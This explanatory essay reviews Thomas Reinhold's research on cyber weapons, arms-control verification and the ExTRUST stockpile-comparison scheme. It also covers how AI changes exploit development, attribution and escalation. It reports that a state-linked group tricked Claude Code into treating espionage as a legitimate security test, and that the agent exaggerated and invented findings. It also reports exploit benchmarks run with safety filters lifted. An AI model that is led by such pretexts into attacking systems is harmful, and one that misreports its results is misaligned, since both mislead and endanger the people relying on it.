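# Thomas Reinhold on how machine learning changes cyber weapons and arms control

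## Who is Thomas Reinhold, and why were cyber weapons hard to control before AI?

Thomas Reinhold is a German computer scientist and peace researcher who studies how states use cyber weapons against each other and how agreements could limit that use. A cyber weapon is software that someone makes or uses to disrupt, damage or spy on another party's computer systems. States have never agreed on a legal definition of the term, or on arms control for such software, meaning limits on its possession, spread or use. In *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) asked how machine learning would change this situation. They expected AI to speed up cyber operations, make them harder to trace and weaken arms control further, though they thought it might also help inspectors. Their argument builds on an older one about why the methods that worked for controlling missiles and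 poison gas don't work for software.

Thomas Reinhold studied computer science and psychology at Chemnitz University of Technology and in 2015 ran the Cyberpeace campaign of a German association of computer scientists, according to PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*. PEASEC is the research group at TU Darmstadt where he wrote his doctorate under Christian Reuter, his co-author on the AI chapter. He has held his post at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) since 2023, according to its staff page, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. The page also lists his 2019 contribution to a collection of internet myths, "Myth #11: Arms control in cyberspace is not possible", a title that reflects fairly well his view that such control is possible.

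The doctorate followed in September 2023. In *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, Reinhold (2023) brought together twelve publications and complained that most work on cyber arms control came from political science, and that few people had worked out which technical properties an inspector could measure. The AI chapter is one of the twelve. It first appeared in October 2022, in a volume that Reinhold edited with the political scientist Niklas Schörnig, and later in a textbook that Reuter edited. For the textbook version, *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) added learning objectives and a few cross-references but left the argument almost word for word the same, so the 2024 text presents a view of AI from 2022.

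### Flaws, exploits and stockpiles

A cyber weapon usually gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw. The payload is the part of the program that then does the spying or the damage.

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, had all of these parts. According to Reinhold and Reuter, the United States and Israel developed it to sabotage a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The technical reports that Reinhold draws on show how much work went into it. Stuxnet used several exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and it could spread on removable drives into a plant with no internet connection. It compared the industrial controllers it found there with a stored description of the Iranian plant and released its payload only if the two matched. It also replaced the file through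 which the control software communicated with the controllers, so that it could change their instructions and hide the change. One version altered the speed of the centrifuges, and an earlier one closed valves to build up pressure inside them. Security specialists already knew that software alone could break machinery, but Stuxnet demonstrated it to governments.

EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, was part of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) stockpile of vulnerabilities and exploits held back for later use. It leaked, and in 2017 the makers of the WannaCry and NotPetya malware used it to cause enormous commercial losses, including in the United States. A state that wants to keep an exploit usable cannot tell the manufacturer about the flaw, so everyone who runs the product stays exposed, including the state's own citizens and companies. Reinhold and Reuter therefore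 consider stockpiling an international threat even when no state attacks anyone.

Most of the state operations they review were espionage, political influence campaigns or attacks on minor systems. They could name only a few programs built and deployed to destroy.

### What inspectors count

Arms control does not require disarmament. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* that a treaty can even set a limit above what the parties already own, if this calms fears of a secret build-up. But for rivals to trust a treaty, it needs verification, a way to check whether the parties keep to it.

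The older treaties did this with fairly practical methods. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of heavy weapons on the continent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force from 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed whole classes of missiles and launchers, while inspectors visited deployment sites and stayed permanently at missile factories. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and destroy them under international supervision, and an annex prescribes how inspectors take and analyse samples. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans the weapons but contains no verification procedure, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

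Where verification worked, inspectors had an object in a known place, which they could count or measure and then compare with a limit. Software offers them very little of this. A file can sit on a server anywhere, or lie in pieces across several data centres, and some of those may stand in countries that never signed the treaty. Counting fails because copying is free. A state could delete an exploit in front of inspectors and keep the same file elsewhere, and a thousand copies of an exploit are no more dangerous than one that its owner can copy at will. (An AI model is also a file, and inherits the difficulty.)

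Cyber weapons are also hard to control because they are dual-use, meaning the same thing can serve civilian and military purposes. Many weapons technologies have this problem, but with cyber weapons it extends to the knowledge itself. Defenders must understand a flaw to repair it, and attackers need the same knowledge to break in, so banning that knowledge would also prevent repairs.

Inspecting cyber weapons also exposes the host to risks that counting tanks does not. An inspector who sees an exploit can then use it or have the flaw repaired, and a search thorough enough to find hidden code would reveal the host's defences.

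### Deciding which programs are weapons

No treaty can limit cyber weapons until someone defines them. The best-known attempt is the Tallinn Manual, a study of international law that independent experts wrote for a NATO-accredited centre. It classifies programs by the injury or destruction they cause or are intended to cause. Other authors look at the attacker's aims and choice of target. Reinhold objects that these tests mostly work after an attack, whereas an export official has to judge a program before anyone has used it.

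His alternative, which he developed with Reuter, relies on features that an expert can find in the code and its documentation. It consists of sixteen parameters. Did the developers tailor the program to one particular target? Did they test it in a dedicated facility? Can its operators steer the payload, or stop the spread with a kill switch? For each parameter the official answers yes, no, partially or unknown. The answers feed into seven indicators:

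- how the program spreads
- how far it acts on its own
- how well people can intervene
- what supporting infrastructure it needs
- how good its exploits are
- what the payload does directly
- what it may do by accident

There is no score at the end. The answers support a judgement, and each state would draw its own line.

Reinhold and Reuter applied the method to three cases and classified two, Stuxnet and TRITON, as cyber weapons. TRITON, malware from 2017, could manipulate the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and its operators appear to have controlled it manually. Emotet did not qualify because it spread through phishing emails to as many machines as possible, relied on publicly known flaws, and made money for its operators, who sold access to infected computers. Reinhold and Reuter add that NotPetya is "presumably" not a cyber weapon either, because its makers also built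 it to spread as widely as possible.

This last verdict is awkward because Reinhold and Reuter themselves use NotPetya as an example of the harm a stockpiled exploit can do, yet a treaty that used this classification would not cover it. Several features that count towards the label, such as careful testing, human control and measures to spare unrelated systems, are ones a military would also add to respect the laws of war. A state could therefore end up outside the treaty by building something cruder. The trial was also limited. Reinhold and Reuter chose the cases when the public verdicts were already known, and they used reports that security firms wrote after dissecting the malware in place of the documents an export authority would demand beforehand. They call the exercise an illustration, not a validation.

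### What ten experts thought

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter asked ten specialists what stands in the way of a treaty, and the problem of definition came up again. The specialists came from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and were chosen for expertise shown in their publications or known to the team first-hand. They included researchers on arms control and cybersecurity as well as people involved in policy. Helene Pleil conducted the anonymous, loosely structured interviews in December 2021 and January 2022 and sorted the statements by theme.

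The obstacles that interviewees raised most often, by far, were states' lack of political will and the lack of an agreed definition of a cyber weapon. Several disliked the term altogether. Interviewees also named dual use and verification, and one compared the hundreds or thousands of tons of agent in a military chemical programme with the cyber equivalent, which "could literally be one laptop". Others pointed to the speed of technical change and to the private companies that own most of the infrastructure. Interviewees explained that political will is lacking because governments are still finding out what these tools can do for them, and each suspects that its rivals would sign a treaty and cheat.

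The team also compared cyber weapons with chemical ones, and asked whether software could be regulated by something like the "general purpose criterion" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose. One interviewee, quoted in the appendix, wanted "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Another thought that the states with such capabilities could realistically agree on which targets are acceptable. Reinhold and his colleagues favor this approach. A ban on certain uses, such as attacks on hospitals, needs no list of forbidden programs or search for hidden files, and it does not go out of date when new malware appears. But a third interviewee said the criterion is useless unless someone can identify the perpetrators. A ban on uses therefore replaces the problem of verification with that of attribution, which means establishing who carried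 out an attack.

The study is based on only ten interviews, and Reinhold, who reprinted it in the dissertation, is open about its weaknesses. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, all came from the Global North, and no second person checked the coding of their answers. Some had written parts of the literature that the team compared the answers with, so the close match between the answers and the literature is weak evidence. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

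### The case that it cannot be done

Burgers and Robinson (2018) had already drawn a harder conclusion in *Keep Dreaming*. They argue that developing a cyber weapon requires a general-purpose computer and an internet connection, and no country that wants a place in the world economy will give up either. A state that restricted its own developers would pay for the enforcement, lose a share of a profitable market and drive its experts abroad. It would also damage its own security research, because the same people develop the weapons and do the research. As a precedent, Burgers and Robinson cite the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption. Opponents printed the source code of one encryption program as a book, which anyone could carry through customs and scan.

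They argue that an agreement among many states would work no better, because cheating is easy and the others cannot tell who cheated. They recall break-ins at US government institutions during the Clinton presidency. American officials suspected Iraq for days, but the culprits were four teenagers, two American, one Canadian and one Israeli. If nobody can trace a weapon to its source, every state has a reason to sign the agreement and then carry on as before.

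Reinhold cites them among the sceptics and answers that people designed cyberspace and keep redesigning it. Unlike the sea or the atmosphere, networks can be built with functions that make checking possible. The dissertation contains some attempts at this, including a scheme for reducing stockpiles without revealing their contents. He would apply such measures only to state systems such as military and intelligence networks. This avoids general surveillance and somewhat weakens the point about computers and internet connections, because nobody would have to police every laptop.

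This is a good reply to the claim that the technology makes control impossible, but a much weaker one to the argument about states' incentives. States would have to agree to the redesign, and some benefit from networks as they are. Reinhold's interviewees mentioned political will more than almost anything else.

Progress in attribution has strengthened Reinhold's position. Reinhold and colleagues note that about ten years before their study, specialists considered attribution a much bigger problem, perhaps an unsolvable one, and that investigators now attribute attacks regularly. *Cyber and digital technologies*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that more states began to name alleged attackers in public in 2025. Better attribution helps a ban on uses because attacks leave traces. It does little for a limit on what states may possess, since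 stockpiles leave none, so Burgers and Robinson's objection still mostly applies to such limits.

### Where the United Nations stands

Diplomats at the UN have also focused on state conduct. A group of government experts issued recommendations on responsible state behaviour in 2015, but its work broke off in 2017. A year later Russia, with Chinese support, proposed an open working group and stressed each state's authority over its national part of the internet. The United States made a rival proposal for a new group of experts to examine how international law applies, without new claims of sovereignty that would conflict with free speech.

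The working group that came out of this period finished its mandate in 2025 and established a permanent body, the Global Mechanism for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. States in late 2026 therefore have a standing forum, but no treaty that limits cyber weapons. SIPRI reports that the dispute over international law outlasted the working group, although 35 states, the African Union and the European Union had by then published their views on how the law applies. A separate treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025, but it deals with crime and does not limit what armed forces and intelligence services stockpile.

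## How does Reinhold expect machine learning to change cyber weapons, and what has happened since?

The obstacles to a treaty would exist without AI, but Reinhold and Reuter also expected machine learning to enter cyber weapons. Their first reason was that defenders have less and less time to respond.

Computers control a growing share of physical equipment, and more of them are connected to each other. Each added device gives attackers another way in, and a fault in one can spread to others that depend on it. Defenders must search the growing volume of data from these devices for signs of an intrusion and react almost immediately. People are too slow for this, so software has to filter the data for them or make the decision itself. Machine learning suits both jobs because it is designed to find patterns in large, noisy collections of data.

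Reinhold and Reuter think that automating enough of this work could lead to a "cyber-vs-cyber" situation, in which software blocks attacks without human involvement. On the offensive side, they point to MONSTERMIND, an NSA-backed program that Edward Snowden exposed, which they describe as an early plan to infect possible targets automatically. They also mention the "defend forward" strategy that the United States adopted in 2018, under which American cyber units constantly operate inside potential adversaries' systems to get early warning of attacks and keep those adversaries busy. Reinhold and Reuter expect other states to copy this and install backdoors abroad in advance, so that they can deliver a payload when they want to.

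The argument about time explains automated defence better than automated attack, because a defender may have only seconds to respond, while an attacker chooses when to strike and can prepare for months. Reinhold and Reuter's second argument matters more for attacks.

### "Natural siblings"

Reinhold and Reuter call cyber tools and AI "natural siblings". An AI system is software, so the people who build cyber tools already have much of the know-how to build and maintain one. Malware also has to keep up with changes in the systems it attacks, so developers often build it as a platform with replaceable parts. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of Flame, a malware platform that analysts examined in 2012. A developer could add a machine learning component to such a platform as another module.

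Training is also cheap, because a programmer can build a simulated network, define every detail of it, and let an AI system practise there as often as its developers like. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that military AI for cyberspace therefore needs less money and research.

Reinhold and Reuter expected some of the military demand for machine learning to come from the commercial market. Security companies were already selling products that use it to watch networks and respond to intrusions. Reinhold and Reuter argued that as these products spread, armed forces would come to accept them and feel constant pressure to deploy something similar for a "supposed" advantage over rivals.

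In all of this, AI sorts data and chooses responses. Reinhold and Reuter wrote almost nothing about AI that finds vulnerabilities or turns them into exploits, although they call both the base material of cyber weapons. They did not fill this gap when they reissued the chapter in 2024.

Reinhold touched on the subject briefly in 2023. The introduction to *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023), which the dissertation says he wrote, lists AI that detects vulnerabilities among the trends that make cyberspace less secure. According to PRIF (2025), he also co-authors a yearly report on technology and arms control whose 2025 edition is about AI. PEASEC's announcement of the report, *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), presents AI as a possible help in verifying treaties and as a cause of rivalry over computer chips.

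The gap is understandable in a text from 2022. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that even the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits with most defences switched off. This was no longer true a few months later.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other models on 898 vulnerabilities from real software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

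For each task, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix, which would have revealed the cause. It then had two hours to build an exploit that let it run code without permission, and had to prove this by fetching a secret string of characters. Another AI system checked whether the exploit used the described flaw. For the main runs, the AI companies lifted their safety filters, and the researchers turned off standard protections in the target software. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with those protections on.

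| Model | Exploits using the given flaw | Exploits using any flaw | Given flaw, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced ten times as many exploits as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. It scored 157 out of 898, but the test's developers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of these flaws can lead to this kind of control, so it achieved roughly a quarter of what was possible. Each model had only one attempt per task. When the team allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past the second hour.

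The protections stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and over four fifths of those by GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88 percent of cases the filter stopped it before it took any action. But the filters only restrict people who use the company's service. A state that trains its own model can leave them out. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months.

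A real intrusion takes more than one exploit, so the UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That was about a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was shrinking quickly.

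### What was new, and what was not

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on how much of this was a real jump. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI adds that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better still.

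The evidence is less clear on how well models find vulnerabilities, because no public test is still hard enough to separate the best ones. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations recorded. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Anthropic had given companies Mythos Preview to check their own software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

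The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were very good at finding flaws. It thinks the newer model improves on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are dangerous, which saves people a lot of checking.

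Wang and colleagues saw models discover flaws, although they weren't testing for this. In 69 of Mythos Preview's runs and 90 of GPT-5.5's, the model got in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. The test used old versions of the software, so some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, and the numbers may overstate how much the models discovered for themselves.

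### A state-linked group uses an AI agent

Tests don't show whether anyone can use these abilities against real targets. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its product Claude Code, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer by itself). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

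Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. It explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of which data to take. The operators had tricked the model into treating the work as a legitimate security test. They had to check what it reported, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

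The case partly matches Reinhold and Reuter's forecast. They expected software to take over decisions because people are too slow. Here people kept the main decisions and handed over the labour, probably to increase scale more than speed up reactions, since undetected spies have little need to hurry. Reinhold and Reuter also imagined AI as a new module inside a malware platform, whereas the Chinese group used an AI agent to control ordinary, freely available security tools as modules.

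Their point about commercial products has held up. They thought armed forces would feel pressure to imitate what companies sell, and this group went further by using a company's product directly. The cheap simulated environments they described also exist. Wang and colleagues packaged their 898 targets so that a machine can reset and score them automatically.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Attackers have long had an advantage because defenders must protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Earlier AI narrowed the gap by letting defenders watch more systems and respond in real time. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that newer models could change this. SIPRI describes gains on both sides in 2025, with attackers using AI to find flaws and evade detection, and defenders using it to spot anomalies.

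There is a good case that machine learning helps defenders. The makers of a program can search their own code before they release it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview reported benefits. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Defenders can also use an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and deserves attention first.

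All of this only helps if somebody fixes the flaw and users install the fix. SWP's *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, reports that many attacks exploit known flaws, which manufacturers could fix but have little incentive to spend money on. Finding more flaws in such products mostly adds to the number left unfixed.

An attacker also needs just one flaw from the list, and exploits now take hours to build. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these become widely available, manufacturers and users will have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers therefore depends a good deal on the software. Browser makers with large security teams can probably patch fast enough, but the owner of an old industrial controller that nobody maintains gains very little from an AI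 that can find its flaws.

### Comparing stockpiles without showing them

State stockpiles add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. ExTRUST, a scheme Reinhold developed with colleagues at TU Darmstadt, would let states find the flaws that several of them hold and consider reporting them. It assumes that governments know a secret flaw endangers their own systems too. It also assumes that they are more willing to give up a flaw that another state knows, because it may no longer work when they need it and a repair would take it away from everybody.

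Suppose State A has stockpiled three flaws, one each in a mail server, a router and a phone. State B has two, the same router flaw and one in a database. Neither will show its list to the other or trust a third party with it.

Each state first describes every flaw in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the product and the faulty function in the code. It turns each description into a hash, a long number calculated from the text, so that identical descriptions produce identical numbers. Both states then add random numbers to their lists until both are the same length, say five entries, to hide how many flaws each state has.

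The states compare their lists using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. For every entry, a state submits two random keys. The calculation returns the first key if another state's list contains the same entry and the second if none does. Everyone can see the returned keys, but only the state that chose them knows whether they indicate a match.

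State A learns that someone else has its router flaw but learns nothing about the database flaw. State B gets the same match and learns nothing about the mail server or phone flaws. If they report the router flaw, the manufacturer can repair it. State A then has two secret flaws left and State B has one, so the number of distinct secret flaws in the world falls from four to three.

Reinhold and colleagues estimate that the joint calculation would take seven minutes for two states with up to 1,000 flaws each, and about eight hours for fifteen states. It prevents an attack that was possible with their first design, a shared ledger of hashes. Any participant could have calculated the hashes of many likely descriptions and checked them against its own copy of the ledger without anyone noticing.

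The scheme can still miss a match, because two teams may describe the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches because false ones would do more to drive states away. A state could also leave its best exploits off the list, or do nothing after a match.

### If flaws become cheap to find

Reinhold and colleagues mention AI-based detection, but they did not work out what it would do to the scheme, so what follows is inference.

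As flaws become easier to find, matches should become more common, because states that point similar models at the same popular software will often find the same flaws. Wang and colleagues found that Mythos Preview exploited 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, which gives a rough idea of how similar the models are. The overlap in the flaws they discover could be smaller. Still, a government that found a flaw with a few hours of computing has good reason to assume that others have found it too. This supports the second assumption behind ExTRUST, that states will more readily give up flaws that others also know about.

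The same change makes each flaw less important. State A can report the router flaw and have its model search for another that evening. Its stockpile shrinks by one, but its ability to attack hardly changes, because that ability now depends on the model and the computers that run it. A limit on stockpiles would then do little to restrain State A, which could keep finding new flaws.

The curl case suggests an exception for well-maintained software. If repeated AI searches leave few flaws in it, replacements become harder to find, and a state again loses something by giving up a flaw. But the manufacturer's own searches would also empty the stockpiles of flaws in such software, with or without an agreement between states. ExTRUST would matter most for widely used products whose makers rarely look for flaws but do fix the ones reported to them.

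If AI makes flaws easier to find, states could also use the scheme to spy. Reinhold and colleagues noticed in their first version that a state could enter guesses about flaws to test what others hold. The joint calculation stops a state from checking guesses in private, but the state can still put them on its own list. With an AI model, State A could find a hundred real flaws in a product that State B is known to target, enter them all and see which ones match. If only two states take part, State A then knows that State B holds every flaw that matched. It could protect its own systems against those flaws and report none of them. A cap on the number of entries would slow this, but it would also limit how much of an honest state's stockpile the scheme could compare.

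## Why does Reinhold think AI could make cyber conflicts escalate?

Besides the risk that a state may choose to use its stockpile, Reinhold and Reuter worry about conflicts that escalate although neither government wants them to. A defence system might act before anyone can check why, leaving its government unable to explain the action to a rival. Or a government might retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with an attack, because software wrongly identified that country as the attacker.

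### Too fast to check

Automated defence is older than machine learning. A conventional program that locks an account after ten wrong passwords follows a rule that a programmer wrote and that anyone with access can look up. A machine learning system doesn't store what it has learned as written rules. It spreads this over a huge set of numbers, so people can see the inputs and outputs but can't reconstruct the reasons for a decision. Researchers call such a system a black box.

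Explainable AI is the attempt to recover those reasons. Some methods are meant to let an operator follow a decision as the system makes it, and intervene if the reasoning looks wrong. Others reconstruct the decision afterwards, which helps investigators but comes too late to prevent anything. In 2022 Reinhold and Reuter considered both purely theoretical. They also doubted that explanations during a decision would be much use in cyber defence even if they worked, because waiting for an operator to read and judge them would lose the speed that was the reason for using the system.

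They call the two "mutually exclusive", which is a bit too strong. It holds for containment, where a few seconds' delay can let an intruder get further, but even there a system can cut a connection first and let a person restore it later. A strike against a computer abroad can usually wait until someone has read the explanation.

Reinhold repeats the black-box point in a section he wrote alone for *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a European Union network of think tanks. He adds that methods for explaining a model make it perform worse and still don't explain a decision as well as a person would, which gives a military buyer a reason to do without them. He also cites a US project called Convergence, which aims to cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it, known as "sensor-to-shooter" time,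 from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The project concerns the battlefield, not computer networks, but it shows that armed forces are prepared to leave a person enough time to approve a target but hardly any to examine it.

The problem described in the 2022 chapter remains. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point write that the defensive agents now in development make decisions that are hard to interpret. A wrong decision can disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for an attacker, and an operator who doesn't know why the agent acted can't tell whether to intervene. They also write that simulated networks usually show the agent the whole network, while real defenders get partial, noisy and late information. This weakens Reinhold and Reuter's point about cheap training in simulations, because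 an agent that did well in training may make mistakes in use.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not help much. Reinhold and Reuter expect operators to follow the machine's suggestion when they are short of time, have no other analysis, or feel that they have no real influence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Operators also rarely know what data the system was trained on, so they can't tell when a situation falls outside that data. Dotterrer and colleagues instead expect people to distrust systems they don't understand and delay using them. Both could happen in the same army, since a ministry may hesitate for years before buying a system that the officer on night duty then follows.

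### An invented crisis

Suppose two countries, Norland and Estia, have moved troops to their shared border. Norland's AI defence system detects an intruder in the network that runs its air-defence radars. The intruder's traffic comes from a server owned by Estia's railway company. Norland's army allows the system to cut off attackers, so within three seconds the system blocks the traffic and disables the server.

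The system then recommends disabling eleven more of the company's servers. The officer on duty has one minute to decide and can't see what the recommendation is based on. She knows she will be blamed if she refuses and the radars fail, so she approves.

The trains in Estia stop, including those that carry its reserves to the border. Estia's generals think an invasion might begin this way, and their government calls Norland to ask what is happening. Norland can say which servers its system disabled and when, but not why the system classified the eleven others as a threat, so it can't convincingly say what the system will attack next. Norland's engineers may work that out within a week, but Estia has to decide tonight whether to put its missiles on alert.

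Reinhold and Reuter worry that a government could lose a way of calming a crisis because it can't explain what its own system did. They consider this unlikely, but point to the debate about using AI in nuclear arsenals to show how much could be at stake.

Estia mostly wants to know what Norland intends, and Norland can still answer that without understanding its model. It can say that nobody planned the strike, and help get the trains moving. Estia may not believe Norland, but it would have the same doubts if Norland blamed a careless officer. Not understanding the model is a bigger problem when Norland promises that the strike won't happen again. To be sure of keeping that promise, Norland would have to switch the system off on the night when it most fears an attack.

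### Blaming the wrong country

Norland's system also assumed that Estia was behind the intrusion, but someone else may have broken into the railway server and launched the intrusion from there.

A state that wants to use force in self-defence has to know who attacked it. But investigators need time to trace a cyberattack, and attackers can copy or alter digital evidence to mislead them. A mistake could draw in other countries, since NATO declared in 2016 that a cyberattack could trigger its members' duty to defend each other.

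In the dissertation, Reinhold uses the TRITON attack on the Saudi plant to show how this happens under pressure. Only a programming mistake by the attackers prevented serious damage. Investigators blamed Iran because of earlier incidents and the tension between Iran and Saudi Arabia, although several other states had the necessary skills. According to press reports, Saudi Arabia feared an immediate second attempt and had hardly any official channels left for asking Iran about the attack.

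Reinhold and Reuter think AI could make such mistakes more likely if governments use it to analyse the evidence. If Norland trained its system mostly on past attacks from Estia, the system may attribute new ones to Estia too. An attacker who knows this can plant clues that the system associates with Estia, such as tools that Estia's hackers often use.

A leaked copy of the defensive model would make the deception easier. The attacker could test an attack on the copy in private and keep changing it until the model misses it or attributes it to someone else. On the real system, each failed attempt might alert the defenders. This method depends on the real model staying the same, which Reinhold and colleagues note is usually the case once a model is in use. Norland could keep training its model on new data so that a stolen copy goes out of date, but that would make the model's behaviour even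 harder to predict. In the legal section of the same paper, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan suggests that one could argue for banning such continued learning in weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

More recent work adds other sources of confusion. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, warn that AI agents can mislead investigators by producing false signals, including invented ones. Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, reports that states increasingly use criminals and their tools, which makes it harder to tell a government operation from an ordinary crime. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) warns that outsiders who want a conflict to continue can wreck an attempt at peace because the two sides can't easily tell who carried out the latest attack.

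A wrong result from the software doesn't have to lead to retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attribution into technical, legal and political parts. An AI system that names Estia has done only the technical part, and Norland's lawyers and ministers could still ask for better evidence. The risk is greatest when a government lets the system act on its own finding, as Norland did.

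### Does the record of restraint carry over?

Most research on past cyber operations has found little escalation. A research summary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concludes that governments tend not to respond to cyber operations at all, partly out of restraint and partly because norms are developing. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, used simulations and surveys to test whether such operations push leaders towards military force, and found that they gave leaders a way out of a crisis without using force.

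But nobody has seen such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) therefore finds no basis for confidence that they would stay harmless in one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) explains why calm years can mislead. States can use cyber operations to relieve pressure in quiet times, but in an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, they have a reason to strike early because they expect cyber capabilities to work best as a surprise.

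Just Security's 2026 article *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that cyber operations between rivals rarely escalated partly because people ran them carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. It warns that autonomous agents could cause accidents. An operation could spread too far, or a rival could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear command system, and there would be less time than before to clear up the mistake. According to the article, the agents probably won't change the basic calculation that keeps states cautious.

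The findings on restraint therefore probably still apply to what governments choose to do. They are much less informative about accidents, because researchers studied operations that people controlled. People mostly still control offensive operations, as in the espionage campaign of 2025, but defence may have moved further from human control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that autonomous defence systems often have no real-time override, because speed is their selling point. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* adds that when such a system blocks, reroutes or deceives an attacker, it can affect networks in other countries even though nobody decided to escalate. An accident like Norland's therefore seems more likely to start with a defensive system than with a planned attack.

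### Proposals from 2026

Just Security considers a complete ban on autonomous cyber agents unrealistic. It wants states to promise not to use them against nuclear command and communications, and to confirm that existing norms protecting civilians and critical infrastructure apply to these agents. In the United States, high-risk offensive operations would need executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, as covert actions already do. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to press for similar red lines that also cover hospitals, and for political approval of high-risk uses.

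A minister cannot approve a response that happens in three seconds, but a government can decide in advance what its system may do without human approval. If Norland had let its system block traffic at home but not disable servers abroad, it could have protected its radars without stopping Estia's trains. It is unclear whether governments will accept such limits. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote" AI agents for both defence and disruption.

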